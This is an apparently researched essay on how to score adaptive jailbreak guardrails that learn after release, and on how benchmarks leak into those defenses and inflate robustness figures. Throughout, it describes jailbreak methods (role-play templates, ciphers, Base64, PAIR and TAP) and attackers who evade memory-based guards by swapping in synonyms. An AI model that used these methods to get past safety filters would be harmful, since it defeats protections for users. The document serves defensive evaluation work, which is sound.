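# Measuring safety defenses that learn from the benchmark used to test them

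## What is an adaptive safety defense, and what does its robustness score measure?

An adaptive safety defense is a filter for a language model that keeps learning after release. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around that training. Production systems therefore often add a guardrail, a separate program that screens the model's inputs or outputs and blocks harmful content. Most guardrails stay fixed after release, but an adaptive one stores the attacks it receives, writes rules from them, or retrains on the ones that got through.

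Researchers usually test a guardrail by sending it a set of attacks and counting how many succeed. That count is hard to interpret when the guardrail learns from the same attacks. A low count may mean that the guardrail can block new attacks, or that it can block only the ones it learned from.

### Jailbreaks, families and two error rates

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce what its safety rules forbid. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails, counts a jailbreak as successful only if the guardrail lets the exchange pass and the model's answer is harmful. The result therefore depends on both the guardrail and the model. If a prompt gets past the guardrail but the model refuses it, the attack counts as a failure.

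Many jailbreaks have two parts, which *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) calls the exploit and the payload. The exploit is wording that stops the model from refusing, such as a long instruction to act as a version of ChatGPT in "Developer Mode". The payload is the harmful question that the attacker adds at the end. Anyone can reuse an exploit with a new payload. An attack family is all the prompts made with the same exploit or attack method, whatever their harmful topic.

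*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the attack family matters in a small experiment with 100 harmful requests. Each request was put through three attack methods: SmartGPT, a template that has the model assemble the request from fragments; Code Chameleon, which hides the request in program code; and plain Base64 encoding. LlamaGuard-8B, a well-known fixed guardrail, blocked 72% of the requests in their original wording, 50% of the SmartGPT versions, 20% of the Code Chameleon versions and 12% of the Base64 versions.

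New families of jailbreaks also keep appearing. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of a ten-month record of jailbreaks and then stopped updating it. Over the next nine months, the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. This decline in detection is the basic reason to let a guardrail learn.

Two rates describe how well a guardrail works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack prompts that get a harmful answer, so lower is better. The false refusal rate (FRR) is the share of harmless prompts that the defense blocks. Neither rate is enough alone; for example, a guard that blocks everything has an ASR of 0%. In tests reported in *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a guard called TrustAgent let through none of the harmful tasks disguised by the attack method FlipAttack, but it also refused 80.7% of the harmless ones. *Membrane* combines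 the two rates into an F1 score, the harmonic mean of 1 − ASR and 1 − FRR, which gives TrustAgent 32.4 out of 100.

An ASR also depends on how answers are judged harmful, so two ASRs are comparable only if they use the same judge. Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, attacked the undefended open model Qwen2.5-7B with Code Chameleon. The ASR was 98.0% when every answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a successful attack. It was 57.0% when a second model graded the answers for harm from 1 to 10 and only grades of 7 or more counted.

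### How a guardrail learns after release

The lightest method is a memory outside the model. In Hu and Hooi's system, the memory starts empty and no weights change. After each answer, the system checks whether an attack has succeeded, and if so it writes a rule of the form "if the request uses this structure, then refuse in this way". The rule describes the attack's wrapper and leaves out the topic, so one rule can cover a whole family of attacks. Choi and colleagues store two conditions in each memory entry, one for blocking an attack and one for allowing a harmless request that looks like it. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) stores the attack prompts themselves. When an attack gets past the input check but the output check catches it, the system stores the prompt, and the input check then measures how similar later prompts are to the stored ones.

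Other systems rewrite prompts. Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, use a small model to rephrase every prompt before it reaches a large one. If the large model refuses, the system treats the prompt as harmful and trains the rewriter to make refusal of similar prompts more likely. It updates the rewriter after every five prompts. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *EvoDefense*, have a guard model write a defensive prompt for each suspicious request. If the answer is still unsafe, the guard tries again, using its earlier failures as context. During testing, the guard's weights are frozen and it doesn't use the samples stored from training, so it adapts only within a single request.

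AdaptiveGuard measures how far a prompt's internal representation lies from the training data and treats distant prompts as possible new attacks. These prompts trigger an update by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts only a small subset of the model's weights. Across the attacks that Yang and colleagues tried, the guard reached its best blocking rate after a median of two updates. *Rapid Response* (2024) had earlier shown that fine-tuning a guard on a few observed jailbreaks could cut the attack success rate substantially, with a modest rise in refusals of harmless prompts.

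Full retraining is the most demanding way to update a defense. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has updated the commercial guardrail of Sangfor, a Chinese security company, since April 2026. Once staff confirm a new threat, software agents generate about 4,000 training examples and keep 50–70% of them, favoring those the current guard gets wrong. The system then trains a new model from the base model on the examples kept from every round so far. Each round takes 16 to 24 hours.

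How a defense learns affects what a tester can hold fixed. Sangfor's guardrail comes in numbered versions, v0 to v6 in the published account, and each version stays the same throughout a test. A rule memory, however, can change after a single prompt in the middle of a test.

### Three meanings of "adaptive"

The literature uses "adaptive" to describe three parties. A defense is adaptive if it learns, as all the systems above do in some form.

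An adaptive attacker adjusts the attack in response to the defense. In the iterative jailbreaks that Kaneko and colleagues defend against, an attacking program reads the model's last answer and rewrites the prompt accordingly. Chang and colleagues had a model replace words with synonyms until prompts no longer resembled the entries in their guard's memory. A learning defense may well be tested without any adaptive attacks. Li and colleagues run one of their main comparisons on transfer attacks, which an attacker prepares against the undefended model and then sends unaltered to the defended one. Piet and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker does not try to get around the detector.

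The third party is the analyst, whoever runs the tests and acts on the results. An analyst is adaptive if the next step depends on earlier test results. Ming and colleagues have automated this role. They use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall on harmful inputs. If a retrained guard scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new data. If it scores at least 95 and has lost no more than 5 points on any older threat, the system deploys it. Results in between lead to a corrective training stage. Each score therefore influences the final guard. The theory of adaptive data analysis covers when results stay valid even though earlier results from the same dataset influenced later analyses. It applies equally to a team that tunes a fixed guardrail by hand after every look at the test results.

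Some researchers use "adaptive" even more loosely. Wang and colleagues call guards "dynamic (adaptive)" if they alter an incoming prompt, for example by perturbing its text, to break an attack, whether or not the guards learn anything.

### Why the test prompts must be new to the guard

A guard that does not change has some true ASR, *a*, on a given population of attacks. If a tester draws *n* prompts from that population at random and independently of the guard, the share that succeeds is an unbiased estimate of *a*, with a standard error of √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). With a true ASR of 10% and 320 prompts, the number in Choi and colleagues' test on the public benchmark HarmBench, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points.

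The argument depends on the *n* prompts having had no influence on the final guard. If the guard has instead stored all of them word for word and blocks exact matches, its measured ASR is 0%, whether *a* is 5% or 95%. A larger test would not reduce the error, because the error is not due to chance.

If a guard changes during its test, there is no longer a single true ASR, *a*, to estimate, because each state of the guard has its own *a* for each population of attacks. When Chang and colleagues started GuardrailAgent with empty knowledge bases and let it learn only from its own misses, its detection rate at the input rose from 0.033 to 0.800 after about 90 attack prompts. In their main experiment, where they had filled the knowledge bases beforehand, the rate was 0.931 when the guard protected the model ChatGLM3-6B. All three figures can be correct, because a detection rate for GuardrailAgent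 applies only to a particular state of the guard and a particular set of attacks.

### Four scores

Published figures for adaptive defenses mostly come from one of four procedures, and papers do not always make clear which.

Re-scoring tests a defense on prompts it has already learned from. This is a sensible way to check that an update has not reintroduced an old vulnerability, but it gives no evidence about how the defense handles any other prompt.

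A test-then-learn score is the average result over a stream, an ordered sequence of prompts. The tester sends each prompt and records the result before letting the defense learn from it. Statisticians call this prequential evaluation. Hu and Hooi use this method, starting with an empty memory, sending the prompts of one attack family in a fixed order, and including early successful attacks in the score. On Qwen2.5-7B under Code Chameleon, the attack success rate (ASR) falls from 57.0% without a defense to 1.4% with theirs. They also measured the ASR in successive batches of 20 prompts, using Gemini 3 Flash as the model under attack. It dropped to near zero after the first batch for all four families they tried. The average therefore includes a short period before the defense has learned the attack family and a long period afterward.

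To measure a frozen score, the tester switches learning off and sends prompts that the defense has not seen. The meaning of the score depends on where those prompts come from. They may be fresh examples from attack families that the defense has already learned, with new payloads in familiar wrappers. If they instead come from families that played no part in the defense's learning or design, the result is a new-family score. It is hard to rule out influence on the design, because the people who built the defense may still have known about an attack that was kept out of its memory.

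Choi and colleagues' results let us compare several of these for a single system. With a frozen memory that already included examples of FlipAttack, the ASR on new FlipAttack prompts was 0.0%. With a frozen memory built from five other attacks, it was 15.0%. When they let that second memory learn from a live stream of FlipAttack prompts, the ASR in the last stretch of the stream was 0.7%. The comparison is imperfect because the first memory came from 80 harmful requests and the second from 28, so part of the 15-point difference may be due to the second memory's smaller size. The 0.7% figure also leaves out the attacks that succeeded at the start of the stream.

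The FRR needs the same care because it changes as the guard learns. In 11 of the 12 live streams that Choi and colleagues ran, it was higher at the end than at the start. In the worst case, a persuasion attack on a tool-using agent, it rose from 5.1% to 17.0%.

### A toy example

In an invented example, a benchmark has ten jailbreak templates with ten prompts each. Without a defense, each prompt has a 0.6 chance of working, and repeating a prompt always gives the same result. The guard starts with nothing blocked. As soon as a prompt succeeds, the guard permanently blocks every prompt from the same template. This is an idealized form of Hu and Hooi's rule memory.

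When the hundred prompts are run as a test-then-learn stream, each template can yield at most one success, because the guard then blocks the template's remaining prompts. If each prompt has a 0.4 chance of failing on its own, the chance that all ten prompts in a template fail is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. The expected total is 10 × (1 − 0.4¹⁰) ≈ 10 successes in 100 prompts, an attack success rate (ASR) of 10%.

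If we send the same hundred prompts again, the guard blocks every template that produced a success, so the ASR is 0%. Fresh prompts from the same ten templates also give an ASR of 0%, unless the guard failed to learn one of the templates, which is very unlikely. With learning turned off, prompts from ten new templates succeed 60% of the time, as they would with no guard.

It helps to put a cruder guard next to this one, a guard that remembers only the exact text of each successful prompt.

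| Score (ASR) | Guard that blocks the template | Guard that blocks the exact prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring | 0% | 0% |
| Test-then-learn | 10% | 60% |
| Frozen, known templates | 0% | 60% |
| Frozen, new templates | 60% | 60% |

The two guards get the same score under re-scoring, although one is useful and the other is close to useless. Their scores differ in the two middle rows. In the last row they are equal again, because neither guard has learned anything that carries over to a new template.

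The right figure to report for the better guard depends on the claim. An operator who expects the same ten templates for the next year should expect an ASR of 0%, so the 10% is too high. Someone who claims that the guard resists jailbreaks it hasn't seen should report 60%. Using the 10% test-then-learn figure for that claim would overstate the guard's robustness by 50 percentage points. Inflation is this gap between the robustness measured under a protocol and the robustness against the attacks the claim is about. The 10% also depends partly on the number of prompts per template. With a hundred prompts per template, the same guard would have an ASR of about 1%.

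Real guards differ from the toy example in two ways. First, some of what they learn carries over to other attacks. When Choi and colleagues filled a guard's memory from one attack and tested it on another, its F1 was on average 87% of its F1 on the original attack. FlipAttack succeeded 15.0% of the time when it was unfamiliar to their guard, compared with 81.3% with no guard, though some of that difference is due to the guard's underlying model, which can recognize some attacks without any memory. Second, learning from one successful attack does not always enable a guard to block the rest of its family. GuardrailAgent detected almost all fixed-template attacks after a few examples, but it did much worse on PAIR and TAP, in which an attacking model keeps refining the wording, so prompts from the same family can have little text in common.

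## How does the benchmark get into the defense?

In the toy example, the benchmark influenced the guard only through attacks that succeeded. In published tests, a benchmark can influence a defense in at least eight ways, some of which don't require training on a test prompt. Nearly all of them make the defense look stronger than it is.

### Shared prompts and shared templates

The most direct route is for the defense to learn from the same prompts that produce its score. Hu and Hooi's rule memory does this, and so does the prompt rewriter of Kaneko and colleagues. They shuffled about 2,000 harmful prompts with about 4,000 harmless ones, and the rewriter kept updating through the whole set. They also ran the rewriter with online learning switched off. When the attack PAIR targeted GPT-4o mini, the harm score from Llama Guard was 0.69 with no defense, 0.43 with the fixed rewriter and 0.30 with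 the learning one. The rewriter's earlier training had excluded PAIR, so 0.43 is roughly its score against an unfamiliar family of attacks. The further drop to 0.30 came from learning during the test.

That drop may not be inflation, because an iterative attacker sends many similar prompts and a deployed rewriter would learn from them too. The 0.30 would be misleading only as a forecast for the first attempts with an unfamiliar attack.

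Repeated passes are harder to justify, because the second pass re-scores the defense on prompts it has already seen. For the toy guard that remembers exact prompts, the average ASR over two passes is 30%, half its first-pass figure, and a chart of ASR by pass would look like rapid learning. This bias favors the defense and grows with every pass. Repeated passes don't cause this problem when the training prompts are separate from the test prompts. Li and colleagues went through their 80 harmful training prompts twice, but they scored EvoDefense on 320 others.

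Even when the training and test prompts are different, they may share a template. This doesn't bias claims about known attack families, but it can greatly bias claims about new ones. In *AegisLLM* (2025), Cai, Shabihi and colleagues describe a defense in which several language-model agents check each request and answer. They tuned the agents' instructions on examples from 5, 10 or 15 attacks, and each time measured refusals on all 15. The refusal rates were 60.7%, 67.0% and 73.0%, respectively. They take this as evidence that the system generalizes from a few examples. However, the system had been tuned on a third of the test attacks when it scored 60.7%, and on all of them when it scored 73.0%.

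We can roughly estimate the refusal rate on unseen attacks. Suppose the system refuses 73% of prompts from attacks it was tuned on, however many there are, and 55% of prompts from the rest. It would then refuse (5 × 73 + 10 × 55)/15 = 61% in the first test and (10 × 73 + 5 × 55)/15 = 67% in the second, almost exactly the published figures. This suggests that the headline number for 15 attacks is about 18 points too high as a forecast for a sixteenth, though the fit doesn't prove that the two assumed rates are right.

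Attack families can also overlap. EvoDefense uses a classifier to decide which requests need a defensive prompt. After training on the attacks GCG and AutoDAN-Turbo, the classifier missed 15.3% of the TAP prompts and 14.7% of the PAIR prompts aimed at the model Qwen-7B. When Li and colleagues added only TAP to the training data, it missed 0.9% of the TAP prompts and 1.3% of the PAIR prompts. The two attacks work in similar ways, so their prompts probably have similar features. Holding out PAIR is therefore a weak test of how a guard trained on TAP handles unfamiliar attacks.

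Templates can also enter through public data. Before their main test, Chang and colleagues filled GuardrailAgent's memory with about 2,400 public jailbreak prompts and summaries of 30 papers on attacks. The 30 include the papers that introduced GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP, which are all in the test. They trace two more of the test templates, AIM and DevMode, to a study that supplied one of the memory's datasets. GuardrailAgent detected 100% of the attacks that used either template. Chang and colleagues don't say whether they removed overlapping prompts. The overall detection rate of 93.9% on ChatGLM3-6B may be a fair forecast for published attacks, since a deployed guard would also have information about those in its memory, but it is a weaker guide to unpublished ones.

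### Choices made on the test score

Developers have to set a guard's thresholds and decide when to stop training it. If they make these choices by looking at the test score, the result will partly reflect luck on that test.

Suppose a guard blocks 90% of all prompts from some attack, and its developers stop training once it blocks at least 95% of a 50-prompt test, which means at least 48 prompts. The guard has an 11% chance of passing a single test by luck. If the developers test ten equally good versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 69%. In practice, all ten versions face the same 50 prompts, so their results are correlated and the real chance is between 11% and 69%. When a version passes, the developers report a block rate of at least 96% for a guard whose true rate is 90%.

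This bias is smaller when the test is larger and researchers check their results on it less often. Publishing the results for every setting also helps. Li and colleagues let EvoDefense retry a request for up to 1, 2, 5 or 10 rounds and reported the results for all four. They used a single round in their main comparison, even though two rounds usually did better.

Designers' choices are harder to account for than thresholds. Designers may see from the test results that the guard fails on ciphers, add a decoding step and run the test again. The benchmark has then shaped the design, even though no prompt enters the guard's memory and its weights may stay frozen during every test. The bias again favors the defense, and nobody can estimate it without knowing how many versions the team tried. Yang and colleagues, Chang and colleagues and Li and colleagues do not report that number.

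Software can now do this work too. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) presents a system that takes an AI agent's failed runs, works out which part of the defense was responsible, and edits that part. Such a system can make many more revisions than a person could, so it is even more important to keep the runs used for revision separate from those used for the final score.

### Labels and judges

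A benchmark includes the correct answers, which a deployed guard usually doesn't have. If a test uses the benchmark's labels as feedback, the guard learns from every mistake without learning anything false. This makes its learning look faster and more reliable than it would be in use.

Cai and colleagues tuned AegisLLM on 50 prompts from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, and 50 from PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. The tuning program had access to labels showing which prompts were harmful. Cai and colleagues then reported results on the same two benchmarks, but they do not state whether they had removed the 100 tuning prompts.

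The direct effect of such an overlap is limited, because memorized items can change a score by at most their share of the test. The same team also used 50 questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Those are about 1.4% of its questions, so memorizing them perfectly could move the score by only about 1.4 points. This limit doesn't apply to what the system learns about a benchmark's style or about where its authors draw the line between harmful and harmless.

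GuardrailAgent gets feedback only from attacks that its output check catches, which shows how much less a defense can learn from without labels. Chang and colleagues looked at jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer from ChatGLM3-6B. The input check missed 13.7% of them, and the output check caught only 15.9% of the ones it missed. The guard would therefore learn from about one in six of the missed attacks, which are the ones it most needs to learn from, while an experiment that supplied the true labels would let it learn from all of them.

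Some systems get their feedback from a judge, a model that grades answers for harm. If the same judge also computes the final score, both the feedback and the score omit the harmful answers it misses. Suppose half of all attacks produce a harmful answer and the judge consistently misses a fifth of these. The undefended model then has a measured ASR of 40%. Once the guard has learned to block every attack whose answer the judge would flag, the measured ASR falls to 0%, but the true ASR falls only to 10%.

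EvoDefense may use the same judge in its defense and its evaluation. A DeepSeek model grades each answer from 1 to 10 for safety. The grades determine which examples the guard trains on and, in tests with several rounds, when the guard may stop retrying. Li and colleagues don't say which judge produced the published attack success rates. If it was the same model, part of the gain from extra rounds is automatic, because the system retries until that model gives a passing grade.

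Regrading the same outputs with a second judge is an easy way to check whether results depend on the first. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o grade the results of seven attack methods on six models and guardrails, then had Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the same recorded outputs. No attack success rate changed by more than about 2 points. The results therefore don't depend on the peculiarities of one judge, though both judges could share a blind spot.

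### Streams without harmless prompts

Most jailbreaks have unusual formats, such as Base64 text, invented characters or pages of rules. A guard that has encountered these formats only in attacks can reach a low ASR by refusing everything with an unusual format. If the test stream contains only attacks, there are no harmless requests for the guard to refuse by mistake. The ASR may be accurate, but it makes the guard look better at recognizing harm than it is.

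The *DARWIN* experiments measure this effect. Qi and colleagues trained a guard against an attacking program that keeps finding new ways to disguise prompts. The program disguised both harmful and harmless prompts, so the guard could not treat a disguise as proof of bad intent. After training, the guard let through 98.8% of the questions in PIQA, a set about everyday physical tasks, and 80.0% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

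Leaving the harmless training prompts undisguised lowered these rates to 81.5% and 59.0%, and removing those prompts lowered them to 58.2% and 25.0%. Both changes also increased the share of harmful prompts that the guard caught, so anyone comparing the three guards on attacks alone would have preferred the two worse ones.

### AdaptiveGuard step by step

AdaptiveGuard deserves a closer look because Yang and colleagues took care to separate their prompts, and several routes stayed open anyway.

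The guard is a version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained to sort about 19,000 short, plainly worded prompts into safe and unsafe. It was also trained on about 17,000 jailbreak prompts from a public dataset, JailbreakV-28k, but only to recognize inputs unlike the plain ones, not to learn which prompts were unsafe.

The test used 1,050 harmful requests from a separate part of the data, divided among ten attacks so that each had its own 105 requests. The attacks included the role-play templates AIM and DAN, several ciphers, Base64 and translation into Zulu.

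The guard first had to detect that these prompts were unusual. One experiment compared four detection methods, each at three thresholds, on the 1,050 jailbreaks and 954 ordinary prompts. The best combination of method and threshold flagged a prompt if it lay farther from the training data than 99% of the training prompts. The next experiment used only the 992 jailbreaks that this detector had flagged.

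For each attack, the experiment held out 50 flagged prompts and gave the rest, about 49, to the guard one at a time. The guard's prediction for each prompt was recorded before the guard was updated on it. After each update, the defense success rate was measured as the share of the 50 held-out prompts that the guard classified as unsafe. One version of the experiment used a fresh copy of the guard for each attack, and another used a single guard that learned all ten attacks in sequence. The single guard reached 100% on every attack. When learning on each attack stopped at a success rate of 95%, the average was 98%, with 86% on Base64, 92% on Zulu and 100% on the other eight.

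This design rules out the most obvious ways for the benchmark to get into the defense. No held-out prompt entered an update, and no harmful request appeared on both sides of the split, so a guard that only memorized exact prompts would have gained nothing on the held-out set. The results are good evidence that about 50 examples of an attack teach AdaptiveGuard to block other harmful requests in the same wrapper. The statistical uncertainty is minor, although a guard with a true block rate of 94% would still block 50 out of 50 about one time in twenty.

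The evidence for resistance to new attacks is much weaker, because the held-out prompts use the same attack methods as the update prompts. AIM and SmartGPT needed only two updates each to reach their best rate. Two examples can't teach a guard much about harmful topics, so it probably learned to recognize the attack's wrapper. The sequential run could have provided a stricter test. The guard had learned nine attacks before its first update on the tenth, so its score on the tenth at that point would have measured resistance to a new attack family. For this run, the paper reports only the rates after learning. It also doesn't specify whether the ten attacks overlap with the templates in JailbreakV-28k.

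The detector's selection removed 58 of the 1,050 jailbreaks. If the guard blocked the other 992 but missed all 58, its success rate on the full set would be 94.5%. The guard might still block some of the 58, because classifying a prompt is a separate step from flagging it, so the effect on these ten attacks is at most moderate. The effect could be much larger for an attack written in ordinary English. If the detector flagged few of its prompts, the guard would rarely learn from the attack, and a test restricted to flagged prompts would leave most of it out.

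The stopping rule is less clear. The authors say that learning stopped once the guard reached 95% on the current attack, but the only rate they describe measuring after each update is on the held-out prompts. If they used that rate, the 98% average includes some of the luck described above. It is also unclear why two results are below 95%. The guard may have run out of update prompts before reaching 95%, or it may have reached it and then forgotten some of what it had learned while training on later attacks. The explanation matters because the authors conclude from this run that the guard retains its knowledge of earlier attacks.

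The most serious gap is that the update stream contained only attacks, so every update pushed the guard toward blocking. In use, the detector would also flag some harmless prompts. Its published precision implies that it flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts as possible new attacks, but none of these went into the updates.

The paper does test the guard on the 954 ordinary prompts after each update, but it reports a single F1 score for the 640 unsafe and 314 safe prompts together. If this is the F1 for detecting unsafe prompts, a guard that blocks everything would score 0.80, since its precision would be 640/954 and its recall 100%. A variant that updated all of the model's weights blocked 100% of the held-out attacks in all ten cases, slightly better than the standard version's average of 99%, but its F1 was 0.80, so it may have been blocking everything. The standard version was not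 blocking everything, since its F1 was 0.85.

Even the standard version may have learned to refuse unusual formats, because all 314 safe prompts were in plain language. A guard that had learned to block all Base64 text, including an encoded pancake recipe, would get the same scores in Yang and colleagues' tests as one that could decode the text and judge the request.

### Six guardrails side by side

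The table compares six adaptive guardrails from 2025 and 2026. "Frozen" means the guard did not learn from the prompts that produced its main score.

| Guardrail | Learns from | Scored on | Frozen? | Harmless prompts scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveGuard, Yang and colleagues | About 49 flagged prompts per attack | 50 other flagged prompts from each of the same ten attacks | Yes | 314, within an F1 score; FRR not stated |
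| AegisLLM, Cai and colleagues | 50 labeled prompts each from StrongREJECT and PHTest | The same two benchmarks; removal of tuning prompts not stated | Tuned before the test | Yes; 7.9% fully refused |
| DARWIN-Guard, Qi and colleagues | Harmful and harmless prompts disguised by its own attacker | Nine benchmarks of harmful prompts; separately, withheld attack families | Yes | Yes; pass rates on eight sets |
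| EvoDefense, Li and colleagues | 80 HarmBench prompts under two attacks | 320 other HarmBench prompts under five attacks; judge not stated | Yes | 200, by answer quality; FRR not stated |
| GuardrailAgent, Chang and colleagues | Public jailbreaks, 30 papers and its own misses | Nine attack methods and a set of jailbreaks from real users; overlap not stated | Not stated | 1,000; 1.6% blocked |
| Online prompt rewriter, Kaneko and colleagues | Other attacks, then the test stream | The same test stream | No | About 4,000, by perplexity |

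Three of the six measure harmless use without giving a refusal rate. Li and colleagues report how often a grading model prefers the defended model's answer to an older model's. For Qwen-7B, this was 78.0% with EvoDefense and 79.8% without it. Kaneko and colleagues use perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a reference answer. Both measures would reflect a large rise in refusals, but averaging could easily hide a small one.

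DARWIN-Guard has the most informative test of the six. Qi and colleagues kept a group of attack families out of both the attacker's development and the guard's training. They combined 30 strategies from these families with 100 harmful requests, removed near-duplicates of anything used in training, and tested every version of the guard on the resulting prompts. The ASR was 54% for an early version, trained when the attacker had 50 strategies, and 26% for a late one, trained when it had 200. It fell only to 49% for a guard whose attacker stayed at 50 strategies. Learning from more attacks therefore helped the guard against families left out of its training.

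The same guard missed an average of 5.0% of the harmful prompts in the nine public benchmarks, compared with 26% in the withheld families. The gap is not a clean measure of how much familiarity inflates the scores, because some of the benchmarks also contain many undisguised requests. The public benchmarks may not be entirely new to the guard either. Its attacker collected strategies from sources including community discussions, and one of the nine benchmarks, JailbreakHub, consists of jailbreaks found in the wild. HarmBench was reserved for the final evaluation, but the paper doesn't report a similar check for JailbreakHub. The paper defines "unseen" as absent from its own training data, because the guard was built on Qwen3Guard, an existing guardrail whose training may have included some of these attacks.

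## Is it enough to score each attack before learning from it?

Test-then-learn scoring prevents any prompt from influencing its own result, which is the most direct way that learning from the benchmark could distort the score. The average over the stream estimates the mean ASR of all the versions of the guard that existed during the test, against attacks that arrive the way the stream delivered them. It doesn't measure the strength of the final guard or its resistance to attacks nobody has seen yet.

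### Where the method comes from

The idea comes from statistical forecasting. Dawid (1984) proposed the prequential approach, short for "predictive sequential", in *Present Position and Potential Developments*. To judge a learning method, we have it forecast each item in a sequence before it receives that item, then compare the forecasts with what happened. The tutorial *Prequential Analysis* uses the term "substitution bias" for the false optimism that arises when an observation contributes to its own forecast. Cross-validation, which rotates the same data between training and testing, also avoids this direct bias. But it allows two items to each help forecast the other, whereas in the prequential approach an item can only help forecast later ones.

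Dawid and Vovk, in *Prequential probability* (1999), state a principle behind this approach. A measure of a forecaster's success should depend only on the forecasts made and the outcomes observed, not on the strategy that produced the forecasts. A tester can therefore score a guardrail from a log of decisions and results, without access to its rules or weights. But two guards that made the same decisions on a stream get the same score, even if one of them would have failed on every other prompt.

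In *Beating the Hold-Out* (1999), Blum, Kalai and Langford extended this approach from forecasting to error rates. In their procedure, progressive validation, a learning program first trains on some examples, then is tested on each example in a test set before learning from it. They proved that the resulting error estimate is as trustworthy as one from an ordinary holdout of the same size, even though the program keeps learning from the test set. In a small simulation, progressive validation with 15 examples in total gave a better classifier and a more accurate error estimate than an ordinary holdout with 19.

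### What the average guarantees

Suppose a tester draws *T* attack prompts independently from one population. Let *r*ₜ be the guard's true ASR on that population just before prompt *t*, and let *x*ₜ be 1 if prompt *t* succeeds and 0 if it fails. The guard at that point depends only on earlier prompts, which are independent of prompt *t*. So, given everything that happened before prompt *t*, the expected value of *x*ₜ is *r*ₜ, which makes each result an unbiased estimate of the current guard's ASR.

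The differences *x*ₜ − *r*ₜ are not independent of one another, because an early success changes the guard and therefore the later risks. But each has mean zero given the past, and that turns out to be enough. A standard inequality for quantities confined to an interval of length 1 says that, given the past, the mean of exp(λ(*x*ₜ − *r*ₜ)) is at most exp(λ²/8) for any λ. If we multiply these limits together, one prompt at a time, we find that the mean of exp(λ*S*) is at most exp(*T*λ²/8), where *S* is the sum of all *T* differences. Markov's inequality limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its mean. It implies that the chance of *S* reaching *T*ε is at most exp(*T*λ²/8 − λ*T*ε), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2*T*ε²). The same limit holds in the other direction, so

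P(|average of *x*ₜ − average of *r*ₜ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2*T*ε²).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the stream average over *T* prompts lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2*T*)) of the average risk of the successive guards. For 520 prompts and 95% confidence, this margin is 6.0 percentage points.

The formula is the same as for a frozen guard tested on *T* fresh prompts, so learning during the test does not reduce precision. The general formula is crude at low rates, so its six-point margin is wide for an ASR near 1%. Blum and colleagues credit the computer scientist Nick Littlestone with a version for rare events. By that kind of argument, seven successes in 520 prompts imply an average risk below about 3%, with 95% confidence.

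The prompts must also be new to the guard, and current work does not always meet this condition. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes StepLearn, an agent that writes rules for itself while it works, and calls this form of learning prequential. StepLearn's average success rate of 59.9% on 155 web tasks covers five attempts at each task. From the second attempt on, the agent may have rules it learned from the same task, so four-fifths of that average is close to re-scoring. Zhao and colleagues also report that StepLearn was already ahead in most settings on first attempts, which are the results the guarantee covers.

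### The guard at the end of the stream

The average score describes a series of guards, but the operator will deploy only one of them, usually the last. The last version has no score because no prompts remain to test it on. Blum and colleagues avoid this problem by proving their theorem for a composite that picks one of the successive versions at random for each new example. The theorem then matches the average score exactly, but nobody would run a guardrail that might revert to its untrained state on any prompt.

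Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile, in *On the Generalization Ability of On-line Learning Algorithms* (2001), found a more practical way to get a single dependable version out of a stream, known as online-to-batch conversion. It works because at least one version must be as good as the average. The tester saves every version, measures each one's average loss on the part of the stream that came after it, and adds a penalty that grows as that part gets shorter. The tester then picks the version with the lowest total. With high probability, its risk exceeds the stream average by no more than a margin that shrinks roughly with the square root of the stream's length. Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile proved a stronger bound in *Improved risk tail bounds for on-line algorithms* (2005).

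For a large model that updates its weights after every prompt, this would mean storing and rerunning hundreds of copies. A rule memory is much easier to handle because it changes only when the system detects a successful attack. A memory that changed seven times has eight versions, each a short text file. I know of no easier way to get evidence about one particular guard from a test-then-learn run.

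The last version of a defense is often the best, in which case the average score understates its performance. But a learner can score well throughout a stream and still end up with little lasting knowledge. Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, built an image classifier, OverAdapt, that trains only on the most recent examples. On a stream of landmark photographs, it identified 82% of the photographs that came next. The final version identified 5% of a set of unseen photographs covering the whole period. A guardrail could likewise forget last month's attacks while learning this week's, and its test-then-learn score would not reflect this unless the old attacks came back during the test.

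### Streams with an order

The derivation uses independence only to equate the expected value of *x*ₜ with the guard's ASR on a fixed population. Without independence, the average still lies within 6 points of the chance, averaged over the stream, that the next prompt succeeds given how this particular stream is generated. Dawid and Vovk rely on the same fact when they show that good probability forecasts match outcomes on average under any joint distribution. But if the stream has a strong order, or an attacker picks each prompt after seeing the guard's last answer, that chance can be far from the guard's ASR on a randomly chosen attack. When it is, the score accurately records the guard's results on that stream but is a poor forecast of its results on another.

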